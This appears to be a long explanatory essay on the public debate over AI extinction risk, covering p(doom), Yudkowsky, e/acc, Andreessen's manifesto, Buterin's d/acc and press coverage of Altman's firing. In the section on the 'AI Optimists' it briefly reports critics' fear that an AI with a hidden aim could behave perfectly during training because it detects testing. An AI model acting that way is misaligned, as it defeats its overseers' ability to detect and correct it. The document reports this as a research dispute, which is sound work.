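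The most damaging omission from a p(doom) figure is how people will respond to the risk. Suppose Dana's neighbor expects a 60% chance of catastrophe on the present course and 10% under a strict treaty, and thinks the treaty has an even chance of happening. His p(doom) is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. Anyone deciding whether to support the treaty needs to know that it would lower the risk by 50 percentage points, which the 35% doesn't show. Low numbers can mislead in the same way. The founder of the voice-generation site 15.ai gave an estimate below 1% in 2026, which sounds optimistic about AI, but he gave it because he expected humanity always to find ways to intervene.

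Skeptics go further and say the numbers measure almost nothing. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI researchers to a roomful of cardiologists who see the same scans and put the risk of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is a fair warning against treating p(doom) as a measurement, but cardiologists have the records of many earlier patients and agree on what heart failure is. Such a wide spread is a reason to doubt every confident estimate, including those near zero. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* was still telling readers that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that insiders use p(doom) regardless.

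### "Death with Dignity" and the charge of defeatism

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which gave his critics a phrase to use against him. He wrote that MIRI had failed to solve alignment, that nobody else would solve it, and that people should now help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He added that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%".

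But he defined dignity as whatever improves humanity's chances. He measured it in log-odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds (the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction) adds one "bit" of dignity. Doubling the odds from even to two to one raises the chance of survival from 50% to about 67%. Going from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 also adds one bit, even though both round to zero. By this measure, people who expect to lose can see that their work still counts.

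Yudkowsky asked himself whether this meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," he answered, and asked how that would improve the odds. He mainly warned against assuming that a doubtful plan will work because everyone is dead otherwise. People who do this, he said, rarely stop at one such assumption. Three independent assumptions that each have a one-in-five chance of being true have less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of all being true, so a plan that needs all three is made for a world that almost certainly does not exist. He also told readers not to lie about the danger or break their ethical rules in desperation, because people could coordinate around an unexpected hope only if they could trust each other.

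So he separated his forecast from his decision to keep working, but the charge of defeatism had some basis. He admitted that he was now "trying a little less hard" after burning himself out, and he ended with a passage that let readers decide whether the post was an April Fools' joke. One prominent commenter rejected the slogan with an obscenity and said that, emotionally, it amounted to giving up. Another reader wrote that realizing nobody knew what to do had finally convinced them to work on alignment. These few comments are not enough to tell which reaction was more common, but more people were bound to hear the slogan than the definition of a bit.

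The essay may have helped to spread the term p(doom), but it did not introduce it, since Shah had used it months earlier. A reader called Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that the essay had started the fashion for p(doom). He replied that he had written about changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number, though the essay made it clear that he thought the chance of survival was close to zero.

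In March 2023 Yudkowsky made his case to a much larger public in TIME magazine. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and for countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. His critics could reasonably call this reckless, since such a strike might start a war. It is harder to call it resignation, because he thought survival was possible in principle. He believed it would take preparation and scientific insight that nobody yet had, and he wanted governments to make time for that work.

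### Two statements and one supposed camp

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published that same month. He had declined to sign it because he thought its signers were asking for too little. They asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilization, but also looked forward to a flourishing future with AI. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

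On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three lab heads had signed the letter calling for a pause.

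A person could sign the May sentence without giving a probability or supporting any particular policy, which probably helps explain why so many prominent people signed it. Signers' estimates, given then or later, varied widely. Bengio put his at about 20% in July 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that December that his was above 80%. In 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Altman would say only that his number was above zero.

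The signers agreed that the risk was worth taking seriously, but that did not make them a camp. Some wanted to stop the race to build advanced AI, while others were competing in it. Still, their names appeared together on a public list under the word "extinction", so it was easy to mistake them for a single group, and the word "doomer" was already available to describe it.

### The ethics camp and the three-sided debate

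Researchers who study the present harms of AI criticized the March letter almost immediately. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, whose work the letter had cited, replied that it focused on imagined future minds and ignored exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. In June the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

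This AI ethics camp argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a claim that researchers later tested in experiments. It also argued that such talk works as a sales pitch. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes three ways the talk could benefit AI companies. It could attract investors and recruits by making a company's products seem powerful, lead to strict rules that burden small competitors more than large firms, and let a company call for regulation of future systems while escaping rules on privacy, copyright or pay today.

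Executives can profit from a warning they sincerely believe, and the warning could still be true. The profit motive also poorly explains some of the other warnings. Hinton, for example, left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Bristow and colleagues also report complaints from those who feared extinction. They thought their critics dismissed catastrophe without sound arguments and relied on insults such as "fearmongering" and "pseudo-religious". They also objected to the description of language models as "spicy autocorrect", which is less accurate now than it was then.

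Adam David Long's *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023) proposed that the dispute would be easier to follow if people saw three sides instead of two. Long's "pragmatists" or "realists" worry about what powerful people will do with AI, his "doomers" about the end of the world, and his "boosters" about missing the benefits. Any two of these camps can unite against the third. The boosters' most militant wing, the effective accelerationists, used "decel" as an insult for anyone who wanted to slow down.

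| Question | Pragmatists | Doomers | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose serious risks that need more regulation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should extinction be a major worry now? | No | Yes | No |
| Could AGI arrive within a few years? | No | Yes | Yes |

Long's example was the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, where Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Long found both of them persuasive but could not reconcile their arguments. LeCun, a booster, expected engineers to solve the problems of a hugely beneficial technology. Mitchell, a realist, doubted that AI could become so dangerous in the near term and worried more about disinformation and jobs.

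When three camps answer a yes-or-no question, at least two must agree, so some such alliances are inevitable. Long's scheme is informative because each of the three possible pairs agrees on an important question. But it sorts people too neatly. Long listed Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, among the pragmatists and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, among the boosters, but both had signed the letter calling for a pause. Readers pointed out that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis fit none of the camps, since they warn of extinction and build the technology anyway, and that Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power. Long conceded that he should have distinguished positions from people. He noted that Mitchell had accepted in an interview that existential risk was possible but gave it a lower priority.

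Bristow and colleagues wrote about a different pair of camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", but they saw the same kind of conflict forming. They feared that people would sort themselves into opposed groups, as they had over climate change and COVID-19, and that the stereotypes would become self-fulfilling. They acknowledged that the differences were real. People close to the Alignment stereotype generally think that somebody could eventually build AI beyond human control, while those close to the Ethics stereotype consider this negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future. People on the Alignment side tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while those on the Ethics side tend to give priority to people who are already badly off. But both groups distrust technology companies and support many of the same rules.

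Their remedies included joint research on disputed facts and what they call "surprising validators", people who openly agree with the other side when they think it is right. This is good advice, but their main argument, which shows that people hold many different views about AI, does not fully address the problem they describe. Groups can dislike each other even when their members' views overlap, as American Democrats and Republicans do. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and thanked none of their advisers by name because the topic was so sensitive, which suggests that the hostility was already real, however much opinions overlapped.

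### Is "doomer" a fair word?

Critics object to "doomer" because outsiders use it to mock people who mostly do not call themselves that. It echoes "OK boomer", a phrase used to dismiss someone without answering them, and it draws attention to the person instead of the argument. People also disagree about what it means. One critic had assumed that it applied to people with a p(doom) above roughly 80%, then asked around at a party and heard several other definitions.

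Defenders of "doomer" can say that it is short, that everybody roughly understands it, and that groups often adopt an insult until it stops hurting. Some people have begun to adopt this one. Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, called himself the "AI doomer" in an episode title in August 2025. That does not settle what to call people who have not adopted the label, such as Bengio and Khan.

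"AI pessimist" is politer than "doomer", but it also leaves unclear whether the person has a bleak forecast or a bleak temperament. "Thinks extinction is more likely than not" is clearer than both labels, and would exclude most of the people who signed the May statement and have given a p(doom). However, it is harder to fit in a headline or a social media post.

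## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, a Twitter user who went by Beff Jezos announced a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"). He wanted people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. The name was a mocking reference to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an account sympathetic to e/acc, Jezos admitted his announcement was something of a "shitpost", an unserious provocation. In July the founders set out the movement's doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

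### From physics to a duty

The notes start with thermodynamics. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as that in sunlight or fuel, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. Living things take in free energy, use it to maintain and copy themselves, and give off waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter can arrange itself in ways that draw more energy from its surroundings, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. The founders of e/acc concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

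The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem associated with the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In a simple form, it says that

(chance of a process) ÷ (chance of the same process in reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat released, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This helps explain why logs burn and ash never turns back into logs. But it compares a process only with its own reverse, so it can't tell anyone whether a log will burn in the first place. To compare two different futures, one also has to know how easily each can come about. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy far faster than a standing forest does, and most forests are not on fire. Physics allows civilizations to grow, but it doesn't follow that physics favors them.

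The founders then extend the idea from life to markets. Evolution favors whatever copies itself well, and intelligence lets living things find resources faster than evolution alone would. The founders describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Under capitalism, these compete for resources, which tend to flow to the ones that are useful to civilization. The founders therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to the philosopher Nick Land. They argue that regulators cannot match it because regulators never have full information, their models of society are too simple, and one corrupt or mistaken person at the top can compromise every level below.

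To show why variety matters, the notes cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half of an economy grows by 2% a year and half by 6%. Average growth is 4% at first, but rises to about 4.04% after a year because the faster half now makes up slightly more of the economy. If every business grew by 4%, the average would stay at 4%.

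But "fitness" here only means growth, so the average rises even if the faster-growing half of the economy sells cigarettes. Variety also helps a population only because some members survive when others fail, which doesn't apply to an experiment that could kill everyone. The founders' point about information is much stronger, and economists have made versions of it for generations. Officials do know less than the people they regulate, and if a world authority made a serious mistake about AI, there would be nobody outside it to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to keep power spread out and write rules that people can revise, but a weaker reason to have no rules, since markets depend on contract law and courts, and prices don't normally include harm to people outside the deal.

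The notes end with the moral conclusion that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilization capture more energy, and that people who slow technology down are working against that will. Early in the notes, matter converts free energy into entropy, but by the end civilization converts it into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity and utility is something people value, and the notes give no argument that more of one means more of the other.

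Even if the universe had a tendency, people would need a reason to go along with it. A reader commenting on the notes made this point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor tells her that the will of the universe is for her to die and return her nutrients to the soil, and he spends the visit describing nitrogen mineralization. His science may be correct, but it gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

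The founders of e/acc could best answer their critics by basing their case on their own values rather than on thermodynamics. They could say that they value life and intelligence, and that physics shows what it takes to sustain them, such as new sources of energy and the freedom to experiment. That is a respectable position, but people who share those values may still think that hurrying AI puts life and intelligence at risk. The founders could also say that resistance is futile because faster societies will outcompete slower ones. This rivalry is a serious problem for anyone who wants a pause, but it shows at most that slowing down would fail, not that it would be wrong. And if acceleration were inevitable, a movement to promote it would be largely unnecessary.

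### Memes, "decels" and a founder's real name

Probably few people joined e/acc because of the fluctuation theorems. The movement spread through memes, live audio rooms on Twitter called Spaces, and the habit of putting "e/acc" in a display name or profile. The New Atlantis names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, among the well-known figures the movement attracted, some of whom added the tag. The tag is easy to add, and readers can see from it which side someone is on before that person has made any argument.

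Accelerationists used the insult "decel" for a type of person rather than a policy, someone timid and fond of red tape, whom they saw taking over the technology industry. Jezos thought the division between accelerationists and "decels" was replacing the one between left and right, and said that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". In an informal Twitter poll, people who identified with e/acc were split about evenly between left and right.

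The founders' considered views were milder than their slogans. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, said he did not want to see one more tweet claiming that e/acc opposed alignment work. He considered such work valuable "reliability engineering", though he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". In March 2023 the musician Grimes told the founders in a Twitter Space that they were frightening people, and that alarmed nonprofits would push for regulation. But the crude slogans were deliberate. Jezos told Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral.

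That article, which Forbes published on December 1, 2023, identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Forbes had matched details Jezos gave about himself with public facts about Verdon, and a forensic expert had compared recordings of their voices. Jezos had about 50,000 followers at the time. One sympathizer accused the press of exposing him to steer the culture away from his ideas. But there was also a good reason to publish, because Verdon had founded Extropic, which was developing AI chips, and so had a financial interest in the policy he was promoting. Extropic had received about $14 million in early funding, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

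Verdon responded the next day by posting a photograph of himself under his own name. Before the end of the month he appeared on Lex Fridman's popular podcast, where, Fortune (2023) reported, he defended billionaires by arguing that their wealth works a little like votes. He also appeared on *American Optimist*, a podcast by the investor Joe Lonsdale. By then "optimist", like "doomer", had become the name of a side in the debate, and Lonsdale introduced e/acc in *Ep 76* as a cultural counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements".

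### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave this side its best-known arguments. In June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement about extinction, a16z published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*.

Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" contains an early and influential argument that fear of AI will lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. Andreessen borrowed the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from economists, who took them from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink ruined lives. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because it closed down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's account, the people who sincerely fear AI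 are Baptists, and the executives who would profit from rules that keep out new competitors are bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the 2010 US banking law passed after the financial crisis, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left the same banks much larger.

In a podcast the following month, quoted by Fortune (2023), Andreessen said that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel". He described the barrier they had in mind as fleets of lawyers, compliance checklists and former officials on the payroll. A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with a licensing rule costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $10 million spends half.

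The bootleggers-and-Baptists argument is a sound warning about how lawmakers should write rules. They can, for instance, exempt small firms or punish harm after the fact instead of requiring a license beforehand. But the argument is not evidence about whether the danger is real. Andreessen accepted this, writing that bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right, and that people should judge both groups' arguments on their merits.

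Andreessen soon broke that rule. He wrote that researchers who study AI risk "are paid to be doomers" and that AI risk had turned into an apocalypse cult. The same reasoning applies at least as well to him. TIME noted that he was selling a vision in which he was heavily invested, since his firm had reportedly backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. These financial interests don't make either him or the researchers wrong.

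Andreessen's main argument was that the fear of AI killing people is a category error. He argued that people and animals fight for survival because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Most people who fear AI would agree that it is not alive. A chess program is not alive either, but it still finds moves that beat a human because its developers built it to win. They fear that a much more capable system will pursue an aim its developers did not intend, and Andreessen did not answer that concern.

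Andreessen made a stronger point when he asked what would show that the alarm was wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near. A warning is not worth much if no result could count against it. People who predict catastrophe should answer him, for example by naming a test that they would expect a dangerous system to fail. Andreessen should answer a similar question, since he does not say what would make him give up his belief that AI will save the world.

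He did accept one of the five risks he discussed, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI to defend against hackers and biological attacks. He also thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI. He wanted the West to let big AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they could, as long as the government did not shield them from competition.

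### "We believe"

In October 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) turned these arguments into a creed. It uses the words "We believe" more than a hundred times. Some of the beliefs are claims that economists can test, for example that markets set wages according to how much each worker adds to production. Others are moral commitments, such as "We believe in bravery, in courage," and others are forecasts, including one that the upward spiral of markets and technology never ends. The Manifesto puts them all in the same form, so readers who doubt the forecast exclude themselves from the "we" that also believes in courage and truth.

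"We have enemies," Andreessen writes, by which he means bad ideas and not bad people. He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has been under way for six decades "against technology and against life", under names that include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "existential risk". People can estimate an existential risk and may find that it is tiny. But if the term itself belongs to a campaign against life, people who estimate the risk at 10% are taking the campaign's side.

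The Manifesto also doesn't maintain its distinction between ideas and people. It later describes the people who hold the bad ideas as "captured" and suffering from resentment, bitterness and rage. Andreessen wants to help them out of their "labyrinth of pain" and invites them to become allies. The change he describes is closer to a conversion than to a revised estimate, and he doesn't allow for opponents who have good reasons for their view.

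In the Manifesto's best-known line, Andreessen writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". *Effective obfuscation*, a critical essay on both e/acc and effective altruism, takes him to mean that people who want guardrails are no better than murderers. Andreessen's charge does contain the serious idea that people who block a cure bear some responsibility for those who die without it, even if nobody can name the victims.

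However, Andreessen's charge of murder could equally be made against haste. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, so that a year's delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths. If AI might also kill all eight billion people, a year of safety work that lowered the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. On those figures, Andreessen's standard would count haste, rather than delay, as murder. Different forecasts could reverse that result, and the word "murder" makes the forecasts harder to discuss.

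Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says that its followers are not utopians. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the text supports him. Andreessen argues against a universal basic income and for American military strength, and he looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more. His line about technology as a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown" adapts one about poetry from the 1909 manifesto of the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. The text closes with a list of "patron saints" that has @BasedBeffJezos at the top and includes Marinetti, Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace.

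Some readers accepted the whole Manifesto. The policy writer James Pethokoukis said in his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in it he disagreed with.

### Loyal to whom?

Andreessen declares that he believes in humanity and that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation may be the most pro-human thing there is. But effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose founder heads his list of saints, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to the e/acc notes, meaning that intelligence does not have to live in human bodies. Jezos and some others called themselves post-humanists and thought that consciousness would have to move into machines to reach the stars. Larry Page reportedly expressed a similar view when he called Elon Musk a "speciesist".

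The founders argued that human intelligence would never have existed if every species among humanity's ancestors had feared new branches of the family tree. They expected people to eventually see loyalty to the human form as they now see the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. Many parents hope their children will surpass them, so it is not absurd to hope that machines will too.

But the argument from ancestry shows only that people should be glad their ancestors did not prevent them from existing. It doesn't show that those ancestors gained by being replaced. People today, unlike their ancestors, can also see a possible successor coming and decide on what terms to build it. The notes present the alternative as preserving humanity "in a static equilibrium", which very few of e/acc's opponents want. A person can hope for new medicines, longer lives and even enhanced bodies, and still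 object to giving up control to something else.

Much also depends on whether the successors would have experiences. If not, replacing people with them would put out the "light of consciousness" that the founders want to spread. The notes dismiss this worry on the grounds that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. Nobody knows whether that is true, but software with no known experiences already does many tasks better than people, with no obvious disadvantage in the market.

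Many of e/acc's critics say they want to slow AI down out of loyalty to humanity, which is close to Chesterton's idea of optimism as an oath. But loyalty doesn't help in choosing between the two sides, because accelerationists who care about people can take the same oath, since millions of people will die of diseases that AI might cure.

### The case for haste

Accelerationists can make a much better case without the cosmic language. Critics have predicted disaster from electric light, cars, radio and the internet, and most of those predictions now look silly. Andreessen points out that people feared mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Given this record, people who say "this time is different" should have to explain why.

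Caution also kills people, though less visibly. Patients who die because regulators took several extra years to approve a drug usually don't appear in the news, unlike patients who die from taking a new one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has criticized e/acc, cites delays to Covid tests, Covid vaccines and malaria vaccines as examples. He also observes that over the past century, better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy far more than both world wars lowered it.

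Nuclear power is the accelerationists' favorite example of caution doing harm. Andreessen regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 plants President Nixon proposed in 1973, and calls the failure to use nuclear energy widely perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. Coal supplied much of the electricity those plants could have produced, and its air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. So people who thought they were choosing safety often chose the more dangerous option. The precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger, is usually traced to West German policy on air pollution and other environmental harm, though Andreessen claims it was invented to stop nuclear power.

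This case is strong enough that anyone who proposes a delay should have to say what would be lost by waiting. But it doesn't show that every alarm about technology is false. Andreessen takes his examples from Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past panics about technology, and a list of panics will leave out the correct warnings about asbestos and leaded gasoline. And as Brown and Duguid pointed out, an alarm can lead people to prevent the predicted harm. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

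The record of past technologies is especially weak evidence about extinction. However dangerous the past was, anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look. Past technologies also differ from advanced AI in that they did not think. Buterin accepts that pessimists about earlier inventions were wrong on balance, but he compares advanced AI to the arrival of humans among the apes rather than to the car or the printing press.

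### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin answered the Manifesto in November 2023 with "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) covered that week. He had shown drafts to people on both sides, including a partner at Andreessen's firm and Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought its direction mattered as much as its speed and should not be left to the profit motive. He proposed "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or "differential", the last meaning that people should speed up some technologies more than others.

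Buterin favors inventions that help people protect themselves over those that help people attack. His examples include clean indoor air, quick vaccines, secure software and tools for checking rumors. If defense is easy, people have less need for a powerful protector, so safety and freedom support each other. He contrasts Switzerland, where mountains have helped a democracy defend itself, with the Eurasian steppes, where conquest was easy.

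He also worried that people might survive superintelligence only as its pets, comfortable but no longer in charge of anything. He asked his followers on three social media platforms whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, they would rather let one body monopolize it or delay it for ten years. He named three possible monopolists, and delay won by a wide margin every time, though his followers are not a representative sample of the public.

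The d/acc approach also has difficulties. Many technologies serve both attack and defense, and research that helps design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus. One reader objected that smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer had all done harm for years before people dealt with them, whereas humanity might get only one try with superintelligence.

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) named a related criticism as the most compelling he had received. The criticism was that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there is not enough time to build all these defenses, so people also have to slow down the dangerous work. For a case where the risk is high and time is short, he preferred legal liability, placed mainly on the users of AI but also on the companies that develop and offer it. He also suggested extending liability to owners of equipment that an AI hacks into,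 which would give companies a reason to secure their systems.

If that was not enough, Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use them to switch off only a rival's machines. He admitted that any government's safety rules would probably exempt its own armed forces, which he considered the most likely cause of a disaster. The scheme is also hard to reconcile with decentralization, because any one of the three bodies could stop all the chips by refusing to sign.

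One self-described techno-optimist was willing to go further than the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter. E/acc has no good word for him, since he wants acceleration but also wants to be able to stop.

### The "AI Optimists"

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took up the name "optimist" for a more technical reason. In late 2023 they launched a website called AI Optimists with an essay titled "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which they called a "tail risk worth considering". That is far below the estimates of many people who worry about AI, but it still amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, whereas Andreessen dismisses the whole idea as superstition.

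Belrose and Pope argued that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents or teachers have over a child. Training directly adjusts the connections inside a neural network to improve its behavior, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Developers can also copy the system, test the copies in thousands of situations and compare the results. Since societies pass on decent values to most children with much cruder methods, Belrose and Pope expected developers to do better with machines. Belrose later added that the argument did not depend on future systems resembling today's language models.

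Their critics replied that seeing every connection in a network doesn't mean understanding what the connections do. Developers might eventually learn to read a network well enough, but they would need to do so before building one that could outwit them. The hardest disagreement is about hidden aims. A person can harbor a secret wish for years without acting on it, but Belrose and Pope thought that training would tend to remove such an aim from a network, because training adjusts the whole system toward good behavior and a hidden plan serves no purpose there. The critics feared that a system with a hidden aim might behave perfectly throughout training because it detected that it was being tested, so there would be nothing to correct.

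Both sides treated this disagreement as one that researchers can investigate. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who described himself as much more pessimistic, welcomed the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He thanked Pope and Belrose for a substantive discussion at a time when he thought personal attacks were becoming more common on both sides.

Even the most careful optimists, Belrose and Pope, used the label for both a forecast and a set of values, though they said so openly. When someone on a forum defined optimism as a tendency to give good outcomes too much weight, Belrose objected that she and Pope were using the word for a belief that alignment is easy, "along with a couple ethical/political values".

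### E/acc in 2026

E/acc has no membership list, so nobody can say how many people still belong to it. By December 2024, when Reason interviewed Verdon about a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the US constitutional right to bear arms, he had begun to stress keeping AGI out of the control of any single company or government. He still wanted AGI to arrive quickly, but his new emphasis brought him closer to Buterin, at least on who should hold the power.

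On January 1, 2026, a16z reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) had discussed the Manifesto, and presented it as a challenge to "the prevailing pessimistic narrative around technology". By then officials in Washington were using several of the Manifesto's arguments.

The belief that people have a moral duty to build superintelligence quickly has also spread from anonymous Twitter accounts into finance. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, first sold shares to the public in June 2026 and was worth more than $2 trillion that September. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that much of its pitch to investors rested on the claim that the industry is close to creating AGI or superintelligence. She complains that mainstream discussion now treats several conclusions drawn from these beliefs as settled fact, including the idea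 that people can only adapt to AI, but ignores the stranger beliefs behind them. Her article calls those beliefs "cult-like", a criticism similar to the one Andreessen had made of the doomers three years earlier.

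## How the press told the story as two camps, and what the public made of it

On November 17, 2023, a month after Andreessen published his Manifesto, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman. It said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Reporters needed an explanation for a major story, and the quarrel between "doomers" and accelerationists seemed to supply one.

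### The firing of Sam Altman

The next day Fortune reported a "leading early theory" that the firing came from tension between OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit and its new power as a company. It linked this to a wider split in the industry between "accelerationists" and "doomers", but said the exact cause was still unclear. Some later accounts were less careful. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that the firing was the culmination of a power struggle between the company's "two ideological extremes", one eager to sell products and the other afraid for humanity. Goudarzi (2023) repeated their account in *A tale of two camps*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Daily Beast attributed the firing to doomerism in the headline of *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023).

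The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* called the two sides "doomers" and "boomers" and offered a commercial explanation for the split. The firms that worried most in public were ahead in the race, had more money and kept their models private. The "boomers" were more often smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software, which anyone can copy and change. Strict rules might therefore suit the doomers' businesses. This commercial account explains more than a clash of temperaments would, but the magazine had to make exceptions for Meta, a giant that gave its models away, and Apple, which barely mentioned AI. It also admitted that the board's reasons for firing Altman were unclear.

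The two-camp story was plausible. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. Two of the four directors who fired Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. A third, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly grown alarmed about the technology.

But several facts fit the two-camp story poorly even then. Altman had signed the statement about extinction in May, and that same month he and Sutskever published a joint call for governance of superintelligence. Three days after the firing, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it, and he joined more than 500 employees in threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI reinstated Altman the next day. Adam D'Angelo, one of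 the four directors who had voted to fire him, kept his seat on the new board.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They found that the board fired Sam Altman because directors had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. In their view, the board had acted within its powers, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

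The new board had commissioned this review and released only a summary, so it is weak evidence on its own. That May, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. OpenAI's new directors replied in the same magazine. They again denied that worries about the pace of AI had led to the firing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

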